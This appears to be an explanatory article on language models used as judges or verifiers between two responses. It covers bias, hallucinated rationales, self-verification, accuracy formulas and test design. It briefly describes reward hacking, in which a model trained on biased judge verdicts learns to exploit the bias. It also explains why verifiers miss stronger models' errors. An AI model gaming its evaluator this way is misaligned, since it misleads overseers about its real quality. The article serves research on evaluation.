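# When to Trust a Language Model That Chooses Between Two Responses

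## What a preference verifier does and how its verdict can go wrong

People increasingly use language models, which are programs that continue text, to compare the output of other language models. This practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for "large language model"), and people use it because human comparison is slow and expensive. The model making the comparison, called the *judge*, receives a question and two candidate responses and states which response is better. Its final choice (first response, second response or tie) is the *verdict*, and the explanation it writes before or with that choice is the *rationale*. A judge is also a *verifier* when its verdict decides which response somebody uses.

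### From prompt to selection

In an invented example, a user asks which planet in the Solar System has the shortest day. A small model answers, "Jupiter. It turns once in just under ten hours." A larger model answers, "Mercury. It is the planet closest to the Sun and completes its cycle in only 88 days, faster than any other planet." Jupiter is correct. The larger model gave the length of Mercury's year instead of its day.

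A program stores both responses, notes which model wrote each, and puts them in random order. Suppose the Mercury response goes in slot A and the Jupiter response in slot B. The program pastes the question and both responses into a prompt, without the models' names, and asks for a short explanation followed by one letter. An *authorship label* is a statement, true or false, of who wrote a response, and *blind judging* is judging without such labels. The judge writes that response A confuses a planet's day with its year and that Jupiter's rotation of about ten hours is the shortest, then ends with "B". The program reads the letter, looks up the response in slot B, and sends the user the sentence about Jupiter.

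Real prompts look much like this. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes one that asks for a short explanation and then the letter A, B or C (for a tie) inside double square brackets. The brackets let a program find the verdict in the response.

That last step can fail on its own. When Zheng and colleagues tried Vicuna-13B, a small open model, as a judge, it broke the required format in 22.5% to 78.8% of cases, depending on the prompt. It would write that answer A was better than answer B, which a person could understand but the program could not read. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a case that was harder to notice because nothing visibly broke. The judge graded single trivia answers, and the program searched each verdict for the word CORRECT before it searched for INCORRECT. Because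 INCORRECT contains CORRECT, the program counted every INCORRECT as a CORRECT. The first run showed 190 correct answers and none incorrect, but the model was far too small for such a score, and the researchers had already read transcripts with wrong answers in them. With pairs, a similar error can follow an *order swap*, which means showing the same pair again with the positions reversed. If the lookup table does not change along with the order, the program picks the response that the judge rejected.

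### Preference as a function, by taste or by correctness

*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) defines a pairwise preference as a function of an input *x* and two outputs *y₁* and *y₂*. The function returns *y₁* ≻ *y₂* if the judge prefers *y₁*, and *y₂* ≻ *y₁* otherwise. This definition doesn't allow ties, so the function returns *y₂* ≻ *y₁* even when the judge has no preference. Many prompts used in practice allow ties for this reason.

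What the function leaves out matters as much as what it takes in. Position is not one of its arguments, and neither is the author's name, so an ideal judge names the same response in either order. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, make the gap between ideal and actual judges explicit. For two responses, their formulation comes to this:

- ideal judge: verdict = *f*(*Q₁*, *Q₂*)
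- actual judge: verdict = *f*(*Q₁*, *Q₂*, *Z₁*, *Z₂*, *C*)

Here *Q* is how well a response does the task, *Z* is the set of features irrelevant to the task, such as tone or formatting, and *C* is the rest of the prompt. The judge is biased if changing *Z* or *C* systematically shifts its verdicts while both responses' *Q* stays fixed. If the judge misestimates *Q* because it lacks the knowledge or cannot follow the reasoning, Zhou and colleagues call this a judgment error.

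*Q* can mean two different things. One is taste. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges compare responses overall and on 87 separate attributes, such as specificity or insight. On one pair of home-workout plans, the 19 judges analysed split 8 to 11 over the winner. All 19 found plan B more specific, and all 18 whose answer stayed the same when the plans were swapped found plan A more insightful. The judges largely agreed about what the two plans were like but weighed those qualities differently. There is no answer key for how to weigh them, so a verdict of taste can only agree or disagree with the choices of some reference group, which the designer has to specify.

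The other meaning is correctness, and here a known answer can settle which response is better. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) label the better response in each pair for each question, and a verdict is right if it matches the label. The clearest test is a *decisive pair*, in which exactly one response is correct, as in the Jupiter pair. If both responses are correct or both are wrong, the choice between them becomes a matter of taste, even if no one intended it to.

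In practice the two standards mix. A response with the right final answer may be harder to read than the other, and a judge told only to pick the "better" one has to decide how to weigh correctness against readability. Cao and colleagues also found that judges who chose different winners still agreed on individual attributes 85.9% of the time on average, but on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time. So some disagreement between judges is about facts rather than taste, and in those cases one of the judges is usually wrong.

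### Three uses, and what a wrong verdict costs in each

Accounts of the method tend to mention two uses. *FairJudge* (2026) lists model evaluation and preference-based alignment, and *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) lists nearly the same pair, benchmarking and reward modelling. A third use is choosing an output while a system is running, which makes the judge a verifier in the most literal sense.

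To rank models, a designer has a judge compare their outputs and counts each model's wins. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes a benchmark of 500 hard prompts in which GPT-4 compared each model's output with that of one fixed baseline model. A single wrong verdict changes a model's win rate by only 0.2 percentage points, but many random mistakes have a larger effect. Suppose a model beats the baseline on 70% of prompts and the judge gets a random fifth of its verdicts wrong. The measured win rate is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. The gap shrinks, but the better model still comes out ahead. If the judge instead favors longer responses, its errors all push in the same direction and can put a long-winded model ahead of a better one.

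When a system uses verdicts at run time, it acts on each one, so errors don't average out. The verdict may concern only a short piece of an answer, as in *MentorCollab* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system for mathematics and general-knowledge questions. A small model (the generator) writes an answer, and at randomly chosen points the system checks whether a larger model (the mentor) would continue with a different word. If so, both write a short continuation, 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the main experiments. In one version, the generator then answers the question "Option A or B?" without being told which model wrote which, and continues from the option it picked. A wrong verdict does no harm if both options would lead to the same result, but on a decisive pair it makes the whole answer wrong, because the generator builds everything it writes afterwards on the bad continuation.

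When a judge's verdicts are used as training data, the response it prefers becomes the "chosen" example and the other becomes the "rejected" one. A model then learns to produce more text like the chosen examples, either directly or through a reward model, a second model trained to score responses. One bad label among many thousands is probably harmless, but if the same error recurs, the model learns it. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model trained on biased verdicts may learn to exploit the bias, picking up habits that win verdicts without getting better at the task. This failure is known as reward hacking. It is also the hardest harm to undo, because the faulty preference stays in the trained model even after the judge is no longer used.

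### Five routes to the wrong response

The table uses the Jupiter pair again, and all of its rows are illustrative examples. In every row, the judge ends with "A" and the user reads that Mercury has the shortest day.

| Failure | What the invented judge does |
|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | It confuses day and year itself, and finds the Mercury response accurate |
| Irrelevant feature | It prefers the Mercury response because it is longer and sounds explained |
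| Random answer | It picks Mercury this time and would pick Jupiter if asked the identical question again |
| Misused guidance | It receives a correct hint about Jupiter's rotation and sets it aside as beside the point |
| Invented fact | It writes that the Jupiter response "comes from an older model with poor astronomy data", though the prompt names no model |

The stored letter is the same whichever failure occurred, so the verdict alone is not enough to identify the failure. This matters because a fix for one failure does little for another.

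Missing knowledge is easiest to see in very small judges. Jayarao and colleagues tested a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on a set of difficult chat comparisons, showing each pair in both orders. It chose the better response 44.5% of the time. They attribute this to a lack of capacity, which seems partly right, but a judge that only lacked knowledge should score close to the 50% expected from guessing. The lower score suggests that the judge favored some feature of the worse responses, or that some outputs contained no usable verdict. Larger judges have gaps too, and a good overall score can hide them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate of seven judges that Li and colleagues compared on 139 hard pairs, at 76.3%, but it was right on only 36.7% of the 30 pairs where the worse response omitted a needed qualification.

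In the earlier formula, *Z* and *C* stand for irrelevant features. Zhou and colleagues sort twelve of these features into four groups: surface qualities of the response (length, confident tone, attractive formatting, citations), cues in the surrounding context, position, and hints about a person's gender or race. They illustrate them with the question of whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. In one example, the wrong response cites volume 4 of a "Principles of Numeric Hierarchy". In another, the prompt includes a claim that 90% of people prefer the wrong response.

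A language model normally draws each word from a probability distribution, so its verdict can differ between two runs on the same prompt. The *flip rate* is how often the verdict changes when the same question is repeated. Judges can also be inconsistent for reasons unrelated to this random sampling. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge? (2025)* had judges score responses one at a time and also compare them in pairs, and the higher-scoring response often lost the direct comparison. Repeating a question will reveal that a judge is guessing, but taking the majority verdict won't fix the problem, because the majority of random verdicts is also random.

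*Guidance* is material from another model or a person meant to improve an answer or a judgment, such as a hint, a continuation or a reference answer. A judge commits *wrongful dismissal* when it rejects guidance that would have led to the better result, and *wrongful trust* when it accepts guidance that leads to the worse one. Even good guidance can make a judge less accurate. When Jayarao and colleagues gave their 0.6-billion-parameter judge a reference answer written by a much stronger model, its accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons fell from 64.0% to 57.1%. References from the stronger model raised a 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on the difficult set from 60.1% to 70.3%. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the small judge ignored the reference or misread it.

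### How an invented fact produces a fluent rationale

The remaining failure is the most likely to deceive a human reader, because the rationale looks like good work. Zheng and colleagues give several examples from GPT-4. One question asked how many integers satisfy |*x* + 5| < 10. Response A correctly said 19, since the integers run from −14 to 4. Response B worked through two cases and found the correct range, but miscounted the integers in it as 20. The prompt told GPT-4 to solve the problem independently before judging, but it reproduced B's solution along with the miscount, declared 20 the correct answer and chose B. When GPT-4 was given only the question, it counted 19.

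So the judge had the ability. It took the false fact from one of the responses it was judging, then presented it in the rationale as an independent check. A reader who followed the algebra line by line would have found nothing wrong until the final count.

A verifier can also confuse one response's text with the other's. In one case, two assistants each listed five artworks to adapt for children, and the user then asked for a plan for "your second example". Assistant A planned an activity around its own second item, a Dalí painting. GPT-4 wrote that the second example was the Mona Lisa, which was on B's list, and preferred B for answering the request. Zheng and colleagues blame a prompt design that split the conversation into two parts, and they report that showing both conversations in full greatly reduced such errors.

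A similar error is the *authorship hallucination*, in which the judge makes a false statement about which model wrote which response, with no support in its prompt. The last row of the table contains an example. Like the miscount, it can supply a premise from which the wrong verdict reasonably follows. A correct verdict also proves little about the rationale, since a judge can choose the right letter after giving an explanation that does not support it.

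### The method's origins in 2023

Language models were already being used to compare responses when Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic study of the practice. They wrote 80 two-part questions (MT-Bench), collected answers from six models, and compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4's agreement was 66% when ties were included and any verdict that changed when the answers were shown in the opposite order was counted as a tie. Both of GPT-4's figures measure agreement with people's preferences, which mostly reflect taste.

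The same work documented biases that later research continued to study. When shown two very similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65.0% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%, and both tended to favour the first position. When the researchers padded 23 answers with reworded copies of their own lists, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time. The evidence for self-preference was weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 25% higher, but both also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the study did not settle whether the models had this bias. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), a post by the same group, was less cautious and listed self-preference as one of four limitations, along with position bias, length bias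 and weak reasoning.

A year later, *JudgeBench* (2024) tested judges on correctness instead of preference, using pairs with one objectively correct response. A judge built on GPT-4o scored 56.57%, not far above guessing. In 2026, Li and colleagues used 350 of the same benchmark's pairs and a stricter measure, which required the judge to pick the correct response in both orders. The newer Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.8%, while GPT-4o scored 51.1%.

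## Working out whether a verifier will improve the result

A verifier can pick the right response most of the time and still make a system worse. The outcome depends on both the verifier and the two sources it chooses between. The sources are easier to measure, so a designer can start by testing them on questions with known answers, without using the verifier.

Suppose a system answers each question once without guidance and once with it, and a verifier then picks one of the two answers. Let *h* be the share of questions on which guidance turns a wrong answer right, and *m* the share on which it turns a right answer wrong. On the remaining questions both answers are right (share *r*) or both are wrong (share *w*), so the verifier's choice doesn't affect the score. Let *aₕ* be the rate at which the verifier accepts the guided answer when guidance has helped, and *aₘ* the rate when guidance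 has hurt. The rate of wrongful dismissal is 1 − *aₕ*, and the rate of wrongful trust is *aₘ*.

| Questions | Right without guidance | Right if guidance is always used | Right with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | *r* | *r* | *r* |
| Both answers wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guidance corrects | 0 | *h* | *h·aₕ* |
| Guidance spoils | *m* | 0 | *m*(1 − *aₘ*) |

Adding up the columns and subtracting gives two formulas:

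- gain over never using guidance = *h·aₕ* − *m·aₘ*
- gain over always using guidance = *m*(1 − *aₘ*) − *h*(1 − *aₕ*)

### How a 70% accurate judge can lower the score

The numbers in this example are invented. Out of 1,000 questions, the system gets 500 right and 300 wrong with or without guidance. Guidance corrects 150 of the other answers and spoils 50. The system therefore gets 550 right without guidance and 650 right if it always accepts guidance. A verifier with *aₕ* = 0.7 and *aₘ* = 0.3 lets through 105 of the 150 corrections and blocks 35 of the 50 spoiled answers, so the system gets 640 right.

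That is 90 more than the system gets right without guidance, and 10 fewer than it would get right by accepting all guidance. A designer who made only the first comparison would report a nine-point improvement and not notice that the system would do better without the judge, by accepting everything. Accepting guidance at random half the time would also beat the unguided score, with 600 right, because this guidance helps more often than it harms. So beating the unguided score is no evidence that a judge can tell good guidance from bad.

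The judge in the example is right on 70% of decisive pairs, but the guided answer is right in 150 of the 200, or 75%, so a rule that always picks the guided answer does better. A judge that is equally accurate whether guidance has helped or harmed beats both fixed rules only when its accuracy is higher than the share of decisive pairs in which the better source is right. If guidance instead corrected 100 questions and spoiled 100, the same judge would still produce 640 right answers, 40 more than either fixed rule.

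Real judges are often more accurate in one case than the other, and it matters a lot which one. Here are three invented verifiers for the original 150 and 50. In each row, the average of *aₕ* and 1 − *aₘ* is 70%.

| *aₕ* | *aₘ* | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 620 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 640 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 660 |

The verifier in the last row accepts half of the spoiled answers, yet it is the only one that beats accepting everything. Rearranging the second formula shows that a verifier does so only if (1 − *aₘ*) / (1 − *aₕ*) exceeds *h* / *m*. When guidance is usually good, a verifier biased towards accepting it is better than a neutral one.

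The most a verifier can add to the better fixed rule is the smaller of *h* and *m*. In the original example, a perfect verifier would reach 700, 50 more than always accepting. If a stronger guide corrected 180 questions and spoiled only 20, always accepting would give 710 and the 70% judge would give 670. Even a verifier that blocked every spoiled answer would need to accept about 89% of the corrections to match always accepting. It makes sense to estimate *h* and *m* first, because if either is close to zero, it is probably best not to use a verifier.

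With real data, a gap of 10 answers in 1,000 would be too small to act on. It is the difference between 45 answers lost and 35 saved, and a different sample of questions could easily reverse it.

### Judges from the same family

The acceptance rates depend on which model is the verifier. Most of the controlled evidence on choosing a verifier comes from settings where it labels a single answer correct or incorrect, rather than comparing two.

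Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models this way, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine sets of problems. They wanted to know how much a verifier helps a system that keeps sampling answers from one model, the solver, until the verifier accepts one. If *s* is the solver's accuracy, *t* the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, their measure is:

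- precision = *s·t* / (*s·t* + (1 − *s*)·*f*)
- verifier gain = precision − *s*

Precision is the proportion of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose a hypothetical solver is right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its correct answers (*t* = 0.9) and 50% of its incorrect ones (*f* = 0.5). Precision is then 73%, a gain of 13 points. If *f* were also 0.9, the gain would be zero. A verifier that accepts correct and incorrect answers at the same rate gains nothing here because the replacement for a rejected answer comes from the same solver and is no better on average. When the choice is whether to use guidance, such a verifier could still improve on never using it.

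Lu and colleagues tested the formula by running the resampling on 144 combinations of solver and verifier. The predictions fitted the results better when they allowed ten attempts rather than three. They treat the formula as an upper limit because a real system eventually has to stop trying. The formula also pools all the questions, but resampling can't help on a question that the solver never gets right.

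The comparison of model families used 21 models with training beyond basic text prediction. Verification helped least when models checked their own answers, slightly more when they checked answers from the same family (such as a larger Llama model checking a smaller one), and most when the solver and verifier came from different families. Better solvers were also more accurate verifiers overall, but they accepted more of the wrong answers when checking themselves or models in the same family. Both findings can be true because if a solver is right 90% of the time, a verifier that approves everything is 90% accurate but doesn't improve the result.

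Training in reasoning improved Qwen3 models' accuracy as solvers by 35.4% on average and made them better at checking other families' answers, but they gained less from checking their own. One possible reason is that these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1–2% for Llama3 and Qwen2.5. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a model can write "wait" without checking anything, and four families is a small sample.

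The other explanation, similarity, is more useful to a designer. Lu and colleagues converted each model's solutions into numerical vectors and measured how close the vectors of different models were. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more of the solver's wrong answers it accepted. Designers could run the same comparison on the judges they are considering. Brand names are a poor substitute for it. For example, the DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, yet they count as a separate family.

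### Accepting one's own errors without knowing whose they are

Blind judging keeps a displayed name from swaying the verdict, but it doesn't solve another problem. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied six fairly small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers produced by all six, in a fresh conversation that didn't show who had written them. The models again judged single answers rather than pairs.

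All six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. After the researchers adjusted for lenient verifiers and for errors that all verifiers tend to accept, the odds of acceptance were between 2.32 and 8.53 times higher when the error was the verifier's own. A verifier that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept about 78% of its own at the lower ratio and 93% at the higher one.

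A model probably favours its own wrong answers mainly because it repeats its mistakes. When a model answered a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. A model that misreads a scan once tends to misread it the same way later, so its old answer looks correct. The models may also recognise their own style, but the effect doesn't require it.

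This undermines the common advice to have the judge solve the problem itself and then compare answers. The paper's headline figure is that verifiers accepted 71.0% of wrong answers in the ordinary setup, though its results table averages closer to 73%. When the model that gave the first answer solved the problem afresh and then compared the two answers, the average in the same table rose to about 90%.

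Jin and colleagues had more success with a procedure called MirageCheck, which in effect turns a single answer into a pair. The model produces a rival answer and identifies a visual detail that would distinguish the two, such as which side of the body a finding is on. It then looks only for that detail, in a fresh conversation that contains neither answer. A last step compares the recorded observation with both answers, in random order, and keeps the original only if the observation supports it. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 39.5%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the rates at which a verifier accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones, rose from about 55.5% to 61.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

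That is still a weak verifier. When the researchers fed verdicts back to the answering model for five rounds of self-correction, ordinary verification lowered accuracy from 41.20% to 38.58%. With MirageCheck, accuracy ended at 41.27%, so the better verifier prevented the drop without improving the answers. Five of the models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones, so the exact rates are unlikely to hold for text, but the direction agrees with what Lu and colleagues found on text.

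Neither study tested a model choosing between its own answer and one from another source, as the small generator in MentorCollab does. If the same tendency holds there, the generator will probably dismiss guidance it should have accepted. On the questions where guidance would have helped, the generator's own answer is wrong, and the reasoning that led to that answer would also lead it to prefer that answer over the guidance.

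### Errors by strong models are harder to catch

Choosing an unrelated judge doesn't help much if the errors are hard to detect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts, then verify one another's answers one at a time. They looked separately at the difficulty of the problem, the strength of the model that wrote the answer (the generator) and the ability of the verifier.

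The generator's strength had the clearest effect on how often verifiers caught errors. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake, so harder problems alone don't explain the gap. Two Qwen models may miss the same kinds of errors, which could account for part of the drop, but nearly all the verifiers showed the same trend. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, make arithmetic mistakes or forget to give a final answer, while strong models more often make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

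*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measured whether a model's explanations help a reader judge if its answer is correct. Across seven models and five benchmarks, larger size and further training made answers more accurate, but the explanations became no more useful for spotting wrong answers, and sometimes less useful.

A designer can turn such rates into a rough forecast for pairs. Suppose a judge assesses two responses separately, picks the one it accepts, and tosses a coin if it accepts both or neither. On a decisive pair its chance of being right is ½ + ½(*t* − *f*), where *t* is its acceptance rate for the correct response and *f* its acceptance rate for the wrong one. Now let Llama-3.1-8B write the unguided answer, let Qwen3-32B supply the guided one, and let Qwen2.5-72B judge. Assume, generously, that the judge accepts every correct answer. The two measured rejection rates then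 give:

- when guidance has helped, the wrong answer is Llama's, *f* is 0.32 and *aₕ* is 0.84
- when guidance has harmed, the wrong answer is Qwen3's, *f* is 0.83 and *aₘ* is 0.415

On the invented 1,000 questions, with 150 corrected and 50 spoiled, this judge yields about 655 right answers, slightly more than the 650 from always accepting. With 180 corrected and 20 spoiled, it yields about 693, fewer than the 710 from always accepting. So a stronger guide makes the verifier less useful, both because there are fewer spoiled answers to catch and because the remaining ones are harder to recognise. A judge that sees both responses together might do better by comparing them, or worse because of position bias, so this forecast is only a placeholder until there are results on labelled pairs.

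On harder problems, verifiers rejected more *correct* answers, while their ability to reject wrong ones showed no clear trend. Zhou, Xu and colleagues noticed that verifiers tend to work out their own solution and compare it with the one they are given, which can lead them to reject a correct answer when their own solution is wrong. In the hard group, 39.1% of GPT-4o's mistaken rejections contained such an error, according to another model's labels. This is a problem for anyone using guidance, because a system needs it most on hard questions.

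On multiple-choice questions, a verifier that works this way can even do worse than guessing. If there are three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it rejects every correct answer, because none matches its own. It also accepts wrong answers about half the time, when the generator chose the same wrong option. Its balanced accuracy would be 25%. The verifiers in the study weren't that bad, but they did fall below 50% on the hardest text-reasoning problems.

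Models that solved more problems were generally better at checking solutions, but the relationship was strong only on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% even as the verifiers got better at solving. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly everything, but they differed by about 10 points as verifiers. JudgeBench, which used pairs of responses, also found a positive correlation between solving and judging.

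A bigger judge is therefore not always worth its price. GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B shrank on very easy problems, on very hard ones and whenever the generator was strong. In those cases, neither verifier raised the share of right answers by more than about 10 points. Verification helped weak and mid-strength generators most. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

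GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer judges would presumably score higher. But generators have improved too, and errors seem harder to catch when they come from a stronger generator. Two Qwen3 models caught more errors on easy problems when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict, but they too missed more errors when the generator was strong.

### Is checking easier than solving?

The case for verifiers often rests on the idea that checking an answer takes less skill than finding it. Sudoku is the standard example, since filling in a hard grid can take a long search, but anyone can check a finished one by looking for repeated numbers. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions about science or general knowledge. Factual answers may be no easier to check than to find. For example, someone who doesn't know which planet has the shortest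 day probably can't tell whether "Jupiter" is correct.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* compared how accurately models solve tasks with how accurately they verify proposed solutions to the same tasks. The models were often worse at verifying, across multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. They accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected incorrect ones, and they missed small errors in nearly correct solutions.

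This result is strange because a model could always verify by ignoring the proposed answer, solving the question itself and comparing. Whenever its own solution was right, its verdict would be right too. As long as each question has a single answer that is easy to compare, this method can't be less accurate than the model is at solving. Guessing also favours verification, since a blind guess between "correct" and "incorrect" succeeds half the time and a guess among four options only a quarter. So if a model verifies answers to such questions less accurately than it solves them, looking at the proposed answer must be making it less accurate, as it did for GPT-4 on the integer-counting problem.

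A model that solves the problem first and then compares the responses with its own answer is still only as reliable as its solving. On the medical images, the models' initial answers were right about 41% of the time, so a guarantee of matching that accuracy helps very little.

A model isn't necessarily a good verifier just because the work is easy to check. In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) used linear equations, where every step can be checked exactly. They showed open models one worked solution at a time and asked whether the final answer was correct, whether the steps were valid and where the first mistake was. Models that did well on solutions in the usual form often failed when the same reasoning appeared in a less familiar but equivalent form. Before task-specific training, they rejected between 75.6% and 85.3% of these valid solutions. Guidance from another model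 may well use an unfamiliar form of reasoning, and a judge with this weakness would reject it even when it is right.

Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that a model's reliability as an evaluator must be measured separately from its accuracy as a solver. The measurement should also account for the prompt, because models in *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* verified more accurately when they were given explicit criteria. Estimates of *aₕ* and *aₘ* are therefore valid only for the judge, prompt and two sources that the designer tested.

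## Testing the judge's accuracy and stability

A designer has to measure the acceptance rates *aₕ* and *aₘ* before the formulas are of any use. The test takes five steps:

1. Collect pairs whose better response is already known.
2. Choose pairs that resemble the ones the judge will see in use.
3. Show every pair twice, with the responses in both orders.
4. Repeat the same questions without changing anything.
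5. Report every result with its margin of error.

### Building pairs from an answer key

When questions have an answer key, a program can do the labelling. *JudgeBench* starts from hard questions of this kind, drawn from college-level exams, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming. GPT-4o answers each question several times, and a program marks the answers. *JudgeBench* discards the question if all the answers are right or all are wrong. Otherwise it pairs a right answer with a wrong one. This produced 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming.

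The same model writes both the right and the wrong response in each pair, so their style is much the same. Pairing a strong model's right answer with a weak model's wrong one would be simpler, but a judge could then score well just by recognising the better writer. The researchers also expected same-model pairs to be hard, reasoning that a model that can't answer a question reliably will struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

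The labels still needed checking, because the marking program sometimes rejected a correct answer over its formatting. A pair built on such an answer contains two correct responses, and a judge could "solve" it by spotting the odd format. The researchers had a second model read each answer and dropped any on which it disagreed with the program. Other pairs built this way need a similar check.

When a single model writes all the pairs, they can be unusually hard for that model to judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct response in 64.3% of GPT-4o's pairs, but in only 44.8% of 270 pairs built from its own answers. Claude's pairs seem to be harder in general, since GPT-4o also did slightly worse on them (53.9%, against 56.6% on its own), but that doesn't account for a drop of about 20 points. Someone ranking judges would want to avoid this effect, but the lower figure is the relevant one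 for a system that uses the same model to write answers and judge them.

*JudgeBench* gives credit when a judge picks the correct response in both orders, or picks it in one order and declares a tie in the other. The paper compares scores with a guessing rate of 50%, which is the right baseline for a judge whose preferences are stable but unrelated to correctness. A judge that guessed at random in each order would score 25%, and one that always picked the first response would score zero. GPT-4o's score of 56.57% is therefore close to the baseline for stable but irrelevant preferences and far above the one for random guesses in each order.

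The early scores are now out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 64.3% was the best result for a model without extended reasoning, and o3-mini reached 80.9% at its highest reasoning setting. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested much newer judges on the same 350 pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.7% with extended reasoning. GPT-5.6 scored 93.1% with reasoning and 84.4% without it, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 70.1%. These figures are somewhat high by comparison because they average over the two orders instead of counting every reversal as an error. The pairs have also been public since 2024, so the questions may have been in newer models' training data.

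A judge's accuracy can also differ between subjects. GPT-4o chose the right response in 75.0% of the mathematics pairs and 59.5% of the programming pairs. When it had to solve the same problems itself, it was right on 58.9% in mathematics and 73.8% in programming. Judging mathematics pairs well, or programming well, is therefore poor evidence that a model can choose between two programs.

### Choosing pairs that resemble the real ones

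Many systems answer from a document that the user or a search tool supplies, and the better response is then the one that fits the document. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench to test judges on this case. It has 2,000 pairs of responses, each with a document, and ranks the criteria explicitly. A response should refuse to answer only if the document lacks the information. If both responses answer, the one that sticks to the document is better. If both stick to it, the more complete one is better, and if they are equally complete, the more concise one is better.

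The pairs fall into eight groups of about 250. Two groups test refusals, one with questions that the document answers and one with questions that it doesn't. The other six test faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, each in question answering and in summarisation. Some labels come from existing human ratings. For others, Xu and colleagues had a strong model write a bad response on purpose. For example, the model refused a question the document answered, invented an answer the document didn't support, or left out some points and expanded on others to keep the length about the same.

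OpenAI's o1 was the best judge at publication, with a *consistent accuracy* of 55.3%. Consistent accuracy is the share of pairs on which a judge picks the better response in both orders, so random guessing gives 25%. o1 is now about two years old, so its average is weak evidence about current judges, and the differences between groups of pairs are more informative. o1 scored 96.0% when the right choice was to answer and 48.4% when it was to refuse. It scored 15.3% on conciseness in question answering, which is worse than random guessing. The worse responses in that group were on average more than twice as long as the better ones, so a preference for length probably explains much of the result.

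The best pairs for testing a verifier that decides whether to use guidance come from the system itself. The runs that measure *h* and *m* already produce them. The decisive pairs where guidance helped give *aₕ*, and those where it hurt give *aₘ*. Pairs where guidance hurt can be scarce. Estimating a rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 pairs, so if guidance makes 5% of answers wrong, finding enough takes about 2,000 questions.

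### Showing each pair in both orders

Suppose a judge sees 200 decisive pairs in both orders and always names a winner. It is right in both orders on 120 pairs and wrong in both on 30. On the other 50, its choice changes with the order. These invented results give three different accuracies:

| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent accuracy | 120 / 200 | 60% | Comparing judges without rewarding a lucky position |
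| Average single-order accuracy | (120 + 120 + 50) / 400 | 72.5% | Predicting results when a system asks once, in random order |
| Accuracy when the verdict is stable | 120 / 150 | 80% | Deciding how far to trust a verdict that survives an order swap |

On each of the 50 unstable pairs, the judge is right in exactly one of the two orders, so those pairs add 50 correct verdicts out of 400. Without ties, consistent accuracy equals single-order accuracy minus half the share of unstable pairs.

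A report should always give the 80% together with the number of pairs it is based on, here 150 out of 200, because a judge that changed its choice on 190 pairs and was right on the other 10 would score 100% on this measure.

The 72.5% can also hide a bias towards one position. If the judge picked the first response every time on the 50 unstable pairs, it would be right on 85% of pairs when the correct response came first and on 60% when it came second. A system that always put the guided answer second would then reject far more good guidance than the average suggests. The designer should report accuracy for each order separately, and the live system should randomise the order.

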